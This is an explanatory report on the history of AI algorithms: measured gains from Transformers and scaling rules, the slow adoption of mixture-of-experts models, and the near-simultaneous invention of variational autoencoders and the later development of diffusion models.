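*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) has the most detailed measurements. Ho and colleagues had earlier estimated that better algorithms made language models 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023, and Gundlach and colleagues wanted to know which algorithms were responsible. They have revised their figures since the first version, and those below are from the latest.

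They first changed one component at a time in a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters and measured how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token. At 5.3, a model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 200 equally likely tokens, so these were very weak models.

| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Newer activation function (SwiGLU instead of GeLU) | 1.17× |
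| Newer way of marking word positions (rotary instead of sinusoidal) | 1.44× |
| Different schedules for the size of training steps | Less than 1.05× |
| Rescaling signals before each sub-layer instead of after it | 1.87× |
| Adaptive step sizes for each weight (AdamW instead of plain gradient descent) | 1.67× |

Multiplying the gains from individual changes suggests that a modern Transformer should be 3.55 times as efficient as one resembling the 2017 design, but the measured factor was 1.33. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would perform worse than it did in a Model T. Swapping parts one at a time therefore exaggerates how much each part matters.

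They then trained modern Transformers, older-style Transformers and LSTMs of different sizes on web text and fitted a curve to the best results of each. They assumed that no model could get below a loss of 1.9, because text is partly unpredictable, and found that the remaining loss fell with training compute C as follows:

- modern Transformer: loss − 1.9 = 86.2 × C^−0.093
- LSTM: loss − 1.9 = 39.7 × C^−0.067

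Because its exponent is larger, the Transformer improves faster as compute increases. To reach a loss 3.4 above the floor (the loss of 5.3 from the first experiment), the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer, and to reach 2.5 above the floor, it needed 29 times as much. By these curves, each tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute multiplies its advantage by about 2.4. The older-style Transformer had an exponent of 0.089, almost the same as the modern one, so the improvements since 2017 seem to have helped about equally at every scale. Sanderson and colleagues had already classed the switch from LSTMs to Transformers as dependent on compute, and this was a direct test of that idea.

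The other scale-dependent change was how developers divided compute between model size and training data. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended putting most additional compute into larger models. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that model size and training data should grow at the same rate, a rule known as Chinchilla scaling after the model they trained to test it. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain from this correction, rather than measuring it, by assuming that the 2022 rule was right and that developers had followed the 2020 one. For many models, though, outsiders don't know which rule the developers used.

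Extending the curves to a typical large training budget in 2023, 1.3 × 10²² operations, gives these estimates:

| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Share of log gain |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early Transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Chinchilla scaling | 3.7× | 16% |
| Other changes | 2.6× | 12% |
| **All changes** | **3,360×** | **100%** |

The shares are calculated from logarithms because the gains multiply. The two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of the total. Most of the gain from "other changes" comes from mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each word. Gundlach and colleagues took the figure for this gain, a factor of two, from other studies.

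The total is 6.5 times smaller than the earlier estimate of 22,000. Better data and many small improvements could account for the difference, but the earlier estimate may also be too high. For small models, all the improvements together came to less than 100×, even with generous allowances for better data and tokenization. Someone who only trained small models would have seen much less algorithmic progress than OpenAI did.

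This also makes it hard to say how fast algorithms are improving. Suppose developers train the same kind of mixture-of-experts Transformer with more compute each year. Their methods appear to become about 63% more efficient every year when compared with LSTMs, but show no yearly improvement when compared with ordinary Transformers, because they stay twice as efficient as those. Some of what people call algorithmic progress may therefore come from training Transformers, which were introduced in 2017, with more compute.

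### How far can small experiments be extrapolated?

Epoch AI finds the case for scale dependence fairly persuasive but objects that it relies heavily on small runs. The LSTM runs used up to about 10¹⁷ operations, so the 2023 estimate extends the curve by about five orders of magnitude. Nobody knows whether the curves stay straight over that range, and the strength of the scale dependence might change with scale.

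The figure of 29 may also depend on a modest extrapolation. By the fitted curve, an LSTM would need nearly 10¹⁸ operations to reach the lower of the two losses, several times more than the largest LSTM run seems to have used. If so, only the figure of 7.9 comes entirely from measurements.

Small changes in the exponents also greatly change the estimated total gain. When Gundlach and colleagues made the gap between the two exponents 25% smaller or larger, while keeping the measured result at 10¹⁶ operations fixed, the estimate ranged from 485× to 35,860×. Scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain, so that conclusion is much more reliable than the 3,360× figure.

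A more serious problem is that the LSTMs may have performed worse than they could have. Researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers, and few did the same for LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues searched for the best step size in a similar way for both kinds of network, but they acknowledge that better settings could narrow the gap. Following earlier advice, they also passed the error back through only 32 tokens at a time in the LSTMs, while the Transformers could use 128. On the other hand, 128 tokens is a very short text, and longer texts might have increased the Transformer's advantage by making its direct links between distant words more useful.

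Other studies give some support. Gundlach and colleagues cite one that found a steeper curve for Transformers than for LSTMs in speech recognition. They cite two more that estimated the Transformer's gain as 60× and 20–50× at 2017 levels of compute, compared with their own estimate of 77×. But they also cite studies in which changing the architecture hardly affected the slope, so the Transformer may be unusual.

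Better data is a rival explanation for much of the progress since 2019. In Patel and Han's *pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), models trained with up to 10¹⁹ operations gained a factor of 12.0 from six years of improvements in public datasets and only 3.7 from improvements in published model designs. The oldest design in the comparison was GPT-2, already a Transformer, so this doesn't contradict the results for LSTMs. It fits the finding that changes to the Transformer since 2017 have helped small models little. Patel and Han warn that their runs were too small to capture gains that appear only at scale.

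### Stated early, valuable later

A scale-dependent idea is easy to write down, but most of its value may appear only years later, when people have enough computing power to use it in large models. If the curves for LSTMs and Transformers hold for very small models, the two designs would perform equally well at about 10¹³ operations. A late-1990s workstation running at 50 million operations a second would have needed two or three days to do that many. Someone who had invented the Transformer in 1998 and tested it on such a machine might have found it no better than an LSTM. This is only a rough illustration, because it extends the curves a thousandfold below the range they were fitted to, and extending them downward is open to the same objection as extending them upward.

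By 2017 the advantage, a gain of 20 or more, was easy to see, and the Transformer beat its rivals on a standard translation test with less training compute. Limited compute therefore helps explain why the idea didn't succeed earlier, but enough was available by the time anyone stated the idea in full.

Other ideas may still be too early. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that some methods could make small models worse and large ones better, so a researcher without much compute would reject them. The opposite mistake is also common. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Compute therefore affects which ideas researchers believe in as well as which ones they can use.

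A scale-dependent idea should therefore become easier to discover as compute grows. In *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, imagines a world that reached 2026 without the Transformer. Even a badly built Transformer might then be 100 times as efficient as an LSTM, compared with 1,000 times for a well-built one, and nobody could overlook a gain that large. Forethought concludes that it would be very hard for such an idea to stay undiscovered for long. This is a good argument for the compute-driven view, provided that compute would have kept growing without the idea.

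### Would progress have stalled without the Transformer?

The writer Gwern and the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano disagreed about this in 2021, during a debate over whether AI might advance very suddenly. Gwern argued that recurrent networks were more than a tweak or two away from Transformers and could not make good use of much more compute. Without the Transformer, Gwern thought, OpenAI might have spent $10 million on a recurrent version of GPT-3, got a disappointing result and stopped. Other companies would then not have built giant models, and progress in language modelling would have stalled, with most networks below 100 million parameters. As evidence, Gwern pointed out that no recurrent network had since appeared that scaled as well.

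Christiano replied that nobody can observe what would have happened, because it depends on what researchers would have tried instead. Attention combined with LSTMs was already popular by 2017. He asked whether Gwern was imagining a world where nobody had proposed attention, one where the proposal had been neglected, or one where everyone used attention for translation but never thought of applying it within a single text. Christiano agreed that Transformers were a big deal, but he thought their actual effects were more informative than their effects in an implausible alternative history.

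The papers of 2016 and 2017 mostly support Christiano. Cheng's team used self-attention, Parikh's used attention without recurrence, and several groups were trying to process whole sentences in parallel. All of this work would have existed without the 2017 Transformer paper. The lack of a good recurrent rival is also weak evidence, because researchers had much less reason to look for one once they had Transformers.

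Still, the last steps took work to find. In a later essay, *You Could've Invented Transformers*, Gwern sketches an imaginary route from simple word counts to the Transformer in which each step solves a problem left by the one before. The step to queries, keys and values is the hardest to motivate, and Gwern says the real discovery took "a huge amount of trial-and-error". That is compatible with a delay of a few years but doesn't make a permanent plateau likely.

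Gwern's better point is that Forethought's thought experiment assumes people would have built the computers of 2026 anyway, when companies paid for them largely because Transformers kept improving with scale. If recurrent networks had given poor returns, compute for language models would have grown more slowly, and the Transformer's advantage would have taken longer to become too large to overlook. Compute would still have grown, because it was already rising fast for notable AI systems before the Transformer, and much of it was used for images and games. A laboratory with that hardware and the attention papers of 2016 would have had the means and a reason to try removing the recurrent network.

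## Mixture of experts: shown at scale in 2017, widely used years later

A mixture of experts is a neural network that uses only a small part of itself for each input. In January 2017, five months before the Transformer paper, researchers at Google showed that the method worked at scale. The Transformer took over language modelling within about three years, but mixtures of experts became standard among large open models only around 2025. Most of the delay seems to have come from the difficulty of running such a network on many chips at once, and from the success of ordinary networks, which were easier to build. A shortage of computing power doesn't easily explain the delay, since the method is designed to reduce computation.

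### Many parameters, few in use

A Transformer has a feed-forward layer after each attention layer. It processes every token separately and, as the machine learning writer Sebastian Raschka explains, typically holds a large share of the model's parameters. A mixture of experts replaces this layer with many feed-forward networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. For a token x, the output is

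y = Σ pᵢ(x) Eᵢ(x), summed over the chosen experts

where Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i and pᵢ(x) is its weight. The router multiplies the token's numbers by a table of learned weights to give each expert a score. In the 2017 version it then keeps the highest scores and applies softmax to them. Suppose four experts score 2, 0, 1 and −1, and the router keeps two. The first and third experts get weights of 0.73 and 0.27, and if their outputs are 10 and 20, the layer's output is 12.7. The other two experts never run. Choosing an expert is a sudden jump with no usable slope, but the weights of the chosen experts change smoothly with their scores, so backpropagation can train the router through them.

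Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 104 billion of them, or 3.7%, for each token. According to Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*, its router picks 16 of 896 experts. If the experts are all the same size, they hold about 2.745 trillion parameters, and each token uses 1/56 of them, or 49 billion. The rest of the 104 billion, 55 billion, are in parts that every token uses, such as the attention layers.

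At two operations per parameter, running K3 on one token takes about 208 billion operations. A dense network of the same size, which uses all its parameters for every token, would need 5.6 trillion. But K3 saves no memory, because all its parameters have to be ready when the next token might use any of the experts. At two bytes per parameter, they take up 5.6 terabytes.

### What people stated in 1991, and what they stated in 2017

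*A Review of Sparse Expert Models in Deep Learning* (Fedus, Dean and Zoph, 2022) traces the method to a 1991 paper by Robert Jacobs, Michael Jordan, Steven Nowlan and Geoffrey Hinton. In the early versions, each expert was a complete network, and the system blended their outputs, much like averaging the predictions of several models. In 2013, David Eigen and colleagues used mixtures as layers inside a deeper network, as people do now, but they still ran every expert on every input, so they saved no computation.

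*Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues, 2017) introduced the version that saves arithmetic. It put a layer of up to 131,072 experts between two LSTM layers and ran only a handful of them for each word. Others had proposed switching off parts of a network between 2013 and 2015, but according to Shazeer and colleagues, none had yet shown massive gains. People build these models today because they can hold many parameters and use few of them at a time. The gap between first statement and demonstration is close to zero for that idea, but 26 years for the older idea of dividing work among learned specialists.

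The 2017 results demonstrated the idea at scale. On a standard test with about 830 million words of news, the best published LSTM had a perplexity of 34.7 after ten passes through the data. A mixture with 4.3 billion parameters reached 34.1 with 6% as much arithmetic per word, and a larger one reached 28.0. In English-to-French translation, a mixture trained for three days on 64 GPUs scored 40.35 on BLEU, while Google's existing system had scored 39.22 after six days on 96 GPUs.

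Computing power probably didn't prevent an earlier demonstration. The reported speed and running time imply that training the least computationally demanding of these mixtures took about 6.4 × 10¹⁷ operations, not much more than AlexNet took in 2012. Memory would have been a bigger problem. At four bytes each, the mixture's 4.3 billion parameters fill about 17 gigabytes, so storing the parameters alone would have required six of AlexNet's three-gigabyte cards, which a company could have afforded. But earlier researchers had tested such methods on collections of at most 600,000 images, which were too small to show what billions of parameters could do. On 100 billion words from Google's news archive, perplexity kept falling as experts were added, up to 68 billion parameters, for a total reduction of 39% with no extra arithmetic per word.

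This history contains no clear case of multiple discovery. Hinton co-wrote both the 1991 and the 2017 papers, and Noam Shazeer co-wrote the 2017 paper, the Transformer paper and the two Google papers that later revived the method. The people who knew the idea best worked at one of the world's leading AI laboratories, so it had not been lost in obscurity.

### Seven years from demonstration to spread

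After 2017, research on mixtures of experts went "relatively dormant", according to a review by Fedus and colleagues, while people concentrated on the Transformer. Lepikhin, Lee and colleagues at Google then combined the two in *GShard* (2020), training a Transformer with 600 billion parameters to translate 100 languages into English. Training took four days on 2,048 of Google's TPU chips, or 22 core-years. Their best dense model had 2.3 billion parameters, took 235.5 core-years to train and translated less well.

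*Switch Transformers* (Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer, 2021) simplified the router to send each token to a single expert. This worked, although Shazeer's team had thought that a router couldn't learn without at least two experts to compare. The models reached the same quality as dense ones up to seven times faster on the same hardware, and the largest had 1.6 trillion parameters. Later in 2021, a Google model called GLaM did better than GPT-3 on tests with no worked examples or only one, using about half the arithmetic per token.

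Few developers outside Google used mixture of experts at first. Developers of open models began adopting it around the start of 2024, when the French company Mistral AI released Mixtral. The table shows some later models. The 2024 figures for DBRX and Grok-1 come from Tramel's *synthetic pretraining tracker*, and the rest come from SemiAnalysis' *Model Architectures*. The figures for DeepSeek-V3 are for the reasoning model that DeepSeek built on it.

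| Model | Released | Total parameters | Used per token | Share used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBRX (Databricks) | March 2024 | 132 billion | 36 billion | 27% |
| Grok-1 (xAI) | March 2024 | 314 billion | 79 billion | 25% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 5.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 117 billion | 5.1 billion | 4.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3.1% |
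| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 3.7% |

DeepSeek-V3 was the most persuasive example. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, report that it took 2.8 million GPU-hours to train, while Meta's dense Llama 3.1 405B took 30.8 million on better chips and performed no better. Llama therefore needed 11 times as many GPU-hours, and it also used 11 times as many parameters per token. This is consistent with the mixture of experts producing most of the saving, but doesn't prove it, because DeepSeek also used lower-precision arithmetic and a more efficient form of attention, and some people doubt its figures.

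### Why it took so long

*Uneven use of experts.* A router tends to favour a few experts, which then train faster and get chosen even more. In one of Shazeer's tests the busiest expert got 17.8 times the average load. If each expert has its own chip, the other chips then spend most of their time waiting. Adding two penalties for imbalance to the training error reduced the ratio to 1.14 and also improved perplexity from 39.8 to 35.6. Fedus and colleagues later used a single penalty for the Switch Transformer, proportional to

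N × Σ fᵢPᵢ

where N is the number of experts, fᵢ is the share of tokens that go to expert i, and Pᵢ is the average weight the router gives it. With four equally used experts this comes to 1, and if one expert gets everything it comes to 4. More compute wouldn't have fixed the imbalance, but researchers had a workable remedy by 2017, so it explains little of the delay after that.

Mixture-of-experts models were sometimes unstable to train. Developers like to train with 16-bit numbers, which are faster to process and send than 32-bit ones, but Lepikhin's team used 32 bits throughout because the shorter format made training unstable. When Fedus and colleagues tried 16 bits, their model failed to learn. They found that only the router's calculation needed 32 bits. With that change, training was stable and ran at 1,390 examples per second, compared with 1,160 when using 32 bits throughout. Their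 model with 395 billion parameters was still sometimes unstable, although the one with 1.6 trillion wasn't. The smaller model did several times as much arithmetic per token, which may have made it less stable.

More hardware did help with memory. The experts have to be spread across many chips, which is a large burden for a laboratory that could otherwise train on a few. By about 2020 the largest dense models no longer fitted on one chip either, so the leading laboratories already had big clusters and were used to splitting models across them. Bigger clusters also let each expert process more tokens at once. If a chip processes 1,024 tokens at a time and each token uses 4 of 256 experts, an expert gets only about 16 tokens, too few for a GPU to work efficiently. Pooling the tokens from 32 chips raises that to about 512.

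Tokens have to be sent between chips to reach their experts, and the results have to be sent back. This usually means two transfers in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. Shazeer and colleagues pointed out that a GPU cluster's computing power can be thousands of times greater than its network bandwidth, so an expert has to do a lot of computation on each token to be efficient. Faster chips alone make this worse, because they finish the computation sooner and wait longer for the network. The remedies were faster networks, larger experts and better software. Before GShard, engineers often had to work out by hand how to divide a model among chips. GShard let them annotate a few parts of an ordinary program, and the compiler then divided the model automatically.

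A company that answers one question at a time has to keep every expert in memory, even though each token uses very few of them. With thousands of users at once, most experts are in use, and the small amount of arithmetic per token becomes a real advantage. Growing demand for chatbots therefore probably made the method more attractive. According to the 2022 review, the DeepSpeed-MoE software also made serving ten times more efficient. Companies could instead train a small dense model to imitate the large one, but small models trained this way from Switch models kept only about 30% of the gain in quality.

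The other reason was competition from dense models. When Fedus and colleagues explained in 2021 why sparse models weren't yet widely used, they began with the "massive success of scaling dense models". They cited Hooker's argument that dense models had an advantage because hardware and methods had adapted to each other. A developer with enough money could get a better model by making a dense one bigger, without any of the problems above. The early mixtures also did worse than expected after fine-tuning, which is extra training for a particular task. The Switch model with 1.6 trillion parameters scored 87.7 on a reading test, lower than the 89.6 scored by the version with 395 billion.

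A 2022 study by Aidan Clark and colleagues gave some evidence that mixtures of experts would stop helping at the largest scale. It found that the gain from sparsity shrank as models grew, and by extrapolation would vanish for models that did as much arithmetic per token as a dense model with 900 billion parameters. But Clark and colleagues had trained every model on only 130 billion tokens. Sanderson and colleagues take the opposite view and class mixtures of experts as scale-dependent, partly because of the infrastructure they need. Both views are uncertain. Switch models with as few as two experts beat dense ones, which is evidence against Sanderson's view. K3 doesn't test Clark's limit because it is far smaller, with 104 billion parameters in use.

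More compute therefore helped with memory and small batches, and made serving more worthwhile, but engineers had to solve balance, stability and communication problems. A shortage of chips may also have encouraged adoption. DeepSeek's chief executive said the company's problem was bans on shipments of advanced chips, not money, and a laboratory that can't buy more chips has a strong reason to accept a complicated method that needs less arithmetic. This fits poorly with the adoption version of the compute-driven view, on which a method should spread as computing power becomes plentiful.

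### How many developers use it?

Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen (2023), in *Who is leading in AI?*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, measured how widely innovations had spread among the largest language models. They took a list of innovations from a survey of language models and traced each to the earliest publication they could find. Then they read the papers on the ten publicly documented language models trained with the most compute by June 2023, and recorded which innovations each model used. The ten included Google's PaLM, DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla, and Meta's LLaMA and OPT.

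Google was responsible for 14 of the 26 company innovations used by at least one of the ten models, OpenAI for 5 and Meta for 3. The models had adopted Google's innovations 55 times in total, OpenAI's 19 times and Meta's 13 times. The mixture-of-experts layer is one of the 26, so at least one model used it. That was presumably PanGu-Σ, a Huawei model with "sparse" in the title of its paper. The others seem to have been dense, so adoption was still rare among the largest documented models six years after the demonstration.

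Cottier and colleagues urge particular caution with these results. A paper may not mention a method that the model's developers used. The origin of an idea can also be uncertain. Cottier and colleagues left out weight decay, a common way of keeping weights small, because one could trace it to statistics from the 1940s, and they dated the mixture-of-experts layer to 2017 instead of 1991. Ranking models by training compute also makes mixture-of-experts models less likely to appear in the top ten, because they need less compute to reach a given quality.

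Their largest problem was how little companies published about their models. They excluded GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 for this reason, although GPT-4 had the largest known training run at the time. Unconfirmed reports in 2023 described GPT-4 as a mixture of experts. If the reports were right, OpenAI, then the most advanced laboratory, had adopted the method by 2022, two or three years before it became standard in open models. The method would then have reached the frontier much sooner after its demonstration than the public record suggests.

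Later counts give very different answers, depending on what they measure:

| What is counted | Period | Share that are mixtures of experts |
|---|---|---|
| Ten largest documented language models | To June 2023 | At least 1 of 10 |
| Downloads of open models from Hugging Face | January–August 2025 | 1.6% |
| Open models in Raschka's gallery | 2026, to late November | 71 of 93 |
| Those with more than 33 billion parameters | 2026, to late November | 57 of 57 |

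Raschka chooses which models to include, and several are variants of a single model, so 71 out of 93 is only a rough guide. The pattern by size is much clearer, since every model above 33 billion parameters is a mixture of experts, compared with 14 of the 36 smaller ones. ByteByteGo's *The Architecture Behind Open-Source LLMs* likewise says that every major open model at the frontier in 2025 and 2026 uses the method.

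The download figure comes from *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025), a study of Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. The 1.6% share was seven times higher than before 2025, but still tiny because most people download small models. The median download in 2025 had 406 million parameters, and few models of that size would benefit from experts. Downloads are also a poor measure of use, because some testing software repeatedly fetches old models without doing anything useful with them, and a company can download a large model once and serve it to millions of people.

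The list of large models is the better measure of when leading systems adopted mixtures of experts, and it shows open models making the change in 2024 and 2025. But Longpre and colleagues cite an estimate that closed models account for 80% of usage and 95% of revenue. Developers of closed models mostly don't publish their designs, so outsiders can't tell when most of the world's AI use moved to mixtures of experts, or whether it has.

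## Variational autoencoders and diffusion models: where the coincidence falls

The variational autoencoder is the first method in this report that two teams published independently within weeks of each other. It is a generative model, a program that produces new examples resembling its training data, and teams in Amsterdam and London described it in December 2013 and January 2014. The diffusion model, the method behind the popular image generators of 2022, has a single first statement, from 2015, but two teams got it to produce good pictures in 2019 and 2020. It is doubtful that this was also a multiple discovery, because the 2020 team had read and used the 2019 paper.

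### How a variational autoencoder works

An autoencoder consists of two networks trained together. The encoder turns a picture into a short list of numbers, called a code, and the decoder learns to rebuild the picture from the code. An ordinary autoencoder can't reliably make new pictures from random codes, because its training doesn't restrict where the codes lie, so most random ones produce meaningless pictures.

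In a variational autoencoder, the encoder gives a mean μ and a spread σ for each number in the code, and the program draws the number at random from a bell curve with that mean and spread. The training error has two parts:

error = reconstruction error + ½ Σ (μ² + σ² − 1 − log σ²)

The second part is zero when every μ is 0 and every σ is 1, and it grows as they move away from those values. This keeps the codes close to a standard bell curve, so the trained decoder can handle codes drawn from that curve.

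The random draw is a problem for backpropagation, which needs to know how the code would have changed if μ had been slightly larger. The solution is to draw the noise separately and write the code as

z = μ + σ × ε

where ε comes from a standard bell curve and doesn't depend on the network. If μ = 2, σ = 0.5 and ε = 1.2, then z = 2.6. Raising μ by 0.01 raises z by 0.01, and raising σ by 0.01 raises z by 0.012. The slopes are therefore 1 and 1.2, and the error can pass back into the encoder as it would through any other step.

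### Two papers within weeks

Kingma and Welling, at the University of Amsterdam, presented the method in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (2013). Rezende, Mohamed and Wierstra, at Google DeepMind in London, presented it in *Stochastic Backpropagation and Approximate Inference in Deep Generative Models* (2014).

Rezende and colleagues wrote that the two approaches "were developed simultaneously", and Kingma and Welling wrote that the London work "was developed independently of ours". Kingma and Welling must have added their sentence in a revision, since it cites a paper that came out after their first version. They had published first and had more to gain from disputing the London team's independence, so their agreement is good evidence of it. The derivations also differ. The Amsterdam team started from the change of variables above, while the London team started from older formulas for averages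 over Gaussian (bell-curve) noise and built models with several layers of random units.

The two teams' reference lists have six works in common, all from 2010 or later. One, from October 2013, presents a method for learning binary codes that Daan Wierstra of the London team helped invent. So the Amsterdam team knew some of the London team's earlier work, though not the paper that matched its own.

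Most of the ingredients were older:

- Price in 1958 and Bonnet in 1964 proved the formulas that the London team used. Opper and Archambeau applied them to statistical models in 2009, and Graves applied them to neural networks in 2011.
- The wake-sleep algorithm of 1995, by Hinton and colleagues, already trained an encoder alongside a generative network. But it gave them separate goals, so improving both didn't guarantee a better model overall.
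- Salimans and Knowles used a similar way of rewriting random samples in 2013, to fit statistical models.

Kingma and Welling's review, *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (2019), also cites a related method, doubly stochastic variational Bayes. The new step in the winter of 2013 was to combine the encoder, the decoder and the noise trick under a single training goal.

### Compute, software or theory?

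Compute is a poor explanation for the timing. Kingma and Welling used an ordinary Intel processor, which took 20 to 40 minutes per million training examples. At that speed, a hundred passes through the 60,000 MNIST digits would take two to four hours. Their digit network had about 800,000 parameters, so by the usual rule those passes would require about 3 × 10¹³ operations, roughly 1/16,000 of what AlexNet needed. A late-1990s workstation could have done this in about a week. Kingma and Welling noted that their method needs the same amount of computation per example as the wake-sleep algorithm. Researchers had been able to run that algorithm since 1995.

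Software probably helped a little. By 2010 the Theano library could compute gradients automatically, which made it much easier to try an unusual training error. But anyone who could program backpropagation by hand could have handled a network with one hidden layer, and the digits used for training weren't new.

Statisticians had recently found ways to fit models with hidden random variables using small batches of data, as people already did with neural networks. Both teams cited this work from 2012 and 2013. Sohl-Dickstein, Weiss and colleagues wrote in *Deep Unsupervised Learning using Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics* (2015) that the wake-sleep idea had remained "largely unexplored for nearly two decades" before a recent explosion of work. I think the best explanation is that several groups were reading the same new papers and trying to solve the same problem. Compute may have contributed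 indirectly, because AlexNet's success in 2012 drew people to neural networks.

Neither team showed the method working at scale. Rezende and colleagues' model scored 86.6 on a measure of error in predicting new digits, where lower is better. Wake-sleep scored 91.3, and the deep belief network, an older design, scored about 84.6. For CIFAR-10, they modeled patches of 8 by 8 pixels rather than whole photographs, even though the photographs are only 32 pixels wide.

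Variational autoencoders then spread as a general research tool for tasks such as converting one person's voice into another's. *From the Expectation Maximisation Algorithm to Autoencoded Variational Bayes* (2020) reported that researchers had cited the Amsterdam paper thousands of times. But variational autoencoders tended to produce blurry pictures, and generative adversarial networks (GANs) soon overtook them at making images. *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014) introduced GANs as pairs of competing networks, in which one makes pictures and the other learns to distinguish them from real ones.

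### How a diffusion model works

To train a diffusion model, a program adds a little random noise to a picture, then a little more, until almost nothing of the picture is left. A network learns to reverse this. If x₀ is the original brightness of a pixel, its value after t steps is

xₜ = √a × x₀ + √(1 − a) × ε

where ε is Gaussian noise and a falls from nearly 1 at the first step to nearly 0 at the last. The formula lets the program jump to any step without simulating the earlier ones. Suppose x₀ = 0.5, a = 0.64 and ε = −1. Then xₜ = 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.2.

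In the version that became standard, the network receives the noisy picture and the step number and guesses the noise. The training loss is the squared error of the guess:

loss = ‖ε − guess(xₜ, t)‖²

For this pixel, a guess of −0.7 gives a loss of 0.09. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise. It removes a small part of the noise that the network detects, adds a little fresh noise, and repeats these two steps, typically 1,000 times.

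Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues first described the diffusion method in March 2015 and released working code. They took the idea from the physics of systems out of equilibrium and also drew on variational autoencoders. Their training goal was similar, they used the Amsterdam team's noise trick to learn how much noise to add at each step, and they thanked Kingma for discussions. Their network predicted the mean and spread of each reverse step, and they trained it to maximize the probability of the training data.

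Their best result was on artificial pictures of overlapping circles, where they beat the previous record. On MNIST they came close to a GAN, scoring 317 bits to its 325 (higher is better). They also generated small colour photographs, but Ho, Jain and Abbeel wrote in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020) that, to their knowledge, nobody had yet shown that diffusion models could produce high-quality images.

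### Two routes to good pictures

Song and Ermon (2019), in *Generative Modeling by Estimating Gradients of the Data Distribution*, started from a different theory. Their network estimated the score, the direction in which to change each pixel to make a picture more typical of the training data. They built on score matching, a statistical method that Aapo Hyvärinen published in 2005, and on a 2011 version that learns from noisy data. If the noisy picture is x + σε, the network's target is −ε/σ. This is the noise ε multiplied by a known factor, so the network learns almost the same thing as a diffusion model.

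They knew the 2015 paper but considered it "not very scalable", because they thought training required simulating thousands of steps for each picture. This seems partly mistaken. The 2015 training objective is a sum with a separate term for each step, so a program can train on one randomly chosen step at a time, as Ho and colleagues later did.

The table gives results on CIFAR-10. The Inception score uses an image classifier to measure how recognisable and varied the generated pictures are, and higher is better. FID compares the statistics of generated and real pictures, and lower is better.

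| Model | Inception score | FID | Reported training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion, 2015 | Not reported | Not reported | Hardware not stated |
| Score network, 2019 | 8.87 | 25.32 | Two Titan XP graphics cards, 200,000 steps |
| Diffusion, 2020, loss based on probability | 7.67 | 13.51 | Time not given separately |
| Diffusion, 2020, simplified loss | 9.46 | 3.17 | Eight-core TPU, 800,000 steps, 10.6 hours |
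| StyleGAN2 with ADA, a GAN from 2020 | 9.74 | 3.26 | Not given in the comparison |

The 2019 model had the best Inception score of any model that didn't use category labels, although some GANs had a better FID. The 2020 model narrowly beat the best comparable GAN on FID. Its FID was 3.17 when measured against the training pictures, which is standard practice, and 5.24 against the test pictures.

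### How independent were they?

The two teams started from different theories and used different networks. Ho and colleagues based their work directly on the 2015 paper and list several differences from Song and Ermon's 2019 method. For example, they scaled down the pixel values as they added noise, and they derived the size of each sampling step from the training process instead of setting it by hand.

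But the 2020 paper came eleven months after the 2019 one and relied on it. Ho and colleagues called the equivalence between the two approaches one of their main contributions and said it guided their design. It led them to the simplified loss, which weights the steps in a way they described as analogous to the 2019 method. This loss improved the FID from 13.51 to 3.17. Without it, their model would still have beaten the 2019 one on FID, but it wouldn't have matched the best GANs.

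Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon had also written a paper together in 2016, on a different subject. This doesn't show that they discussed diffusion, and the citations are much stronger evidence.

The two papers have partly independent origins, but the second success wasn't independent of the first. They can count as a multiple discovery only under a loose definition that includes two teams reaching the same result by different routes, even when one helps the other.

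It also isn't clear that either paper was a demonstration at scale. CIFAR-10 pictures are tiny. On 256-pixel-wide pictures of churches, the 2020 model had an FID of 7.89, worse than StyleGAN2's 3.86. Prafulla Dhariwal and Alex Nichol at OpenAI reported beating the best GANs on ImageNet in 2021. If that was the demonstration at scale, the coincidence of 2019 and 2020 came at an earlier stage, when diffusion models first looked promising.

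One could instead treat the 2019 paper as a second statement of the 2015 idea, although it came four years later and its team cited the earlier work. *Tracing the Principles Behind Modern Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2026), which both 2019 authors co-wrote, describes diffusion and score-based models as "the same recipe" with different prediction targets.

### Why the 2015 model had to wait

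The 2015 model "lay dormant" until two graduate students made technical breakthroughs, according to Quanta Magazine's *The Physics Principle That Inspired Modern AI Art* (2023). Faster hardware was only part of the reason for its revival. Ho and colleagues compared their TPU to eight V100 graphics cards. By that comparison, training on CIFAR-10 took about 85 card-hours. If a good card in 2015 was ten times slower, four such cards would have needed about nine days.

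The standard model for larger pictures of bedrooms trained for 2.4 million steps at 2.2 steps per second, which took nearly 13 days on the TPU and would have taken more than eight months on the same four older cards. Testing was also slow because each picture required 1,000 runs of the network. Making the 50,000 small pictures needed for one FID score took about 55 minutes on the TPU and would have taken about 18 hours on the cards. A university group in 2015 could have trained the small model but would have had trouble trying many versions of it.

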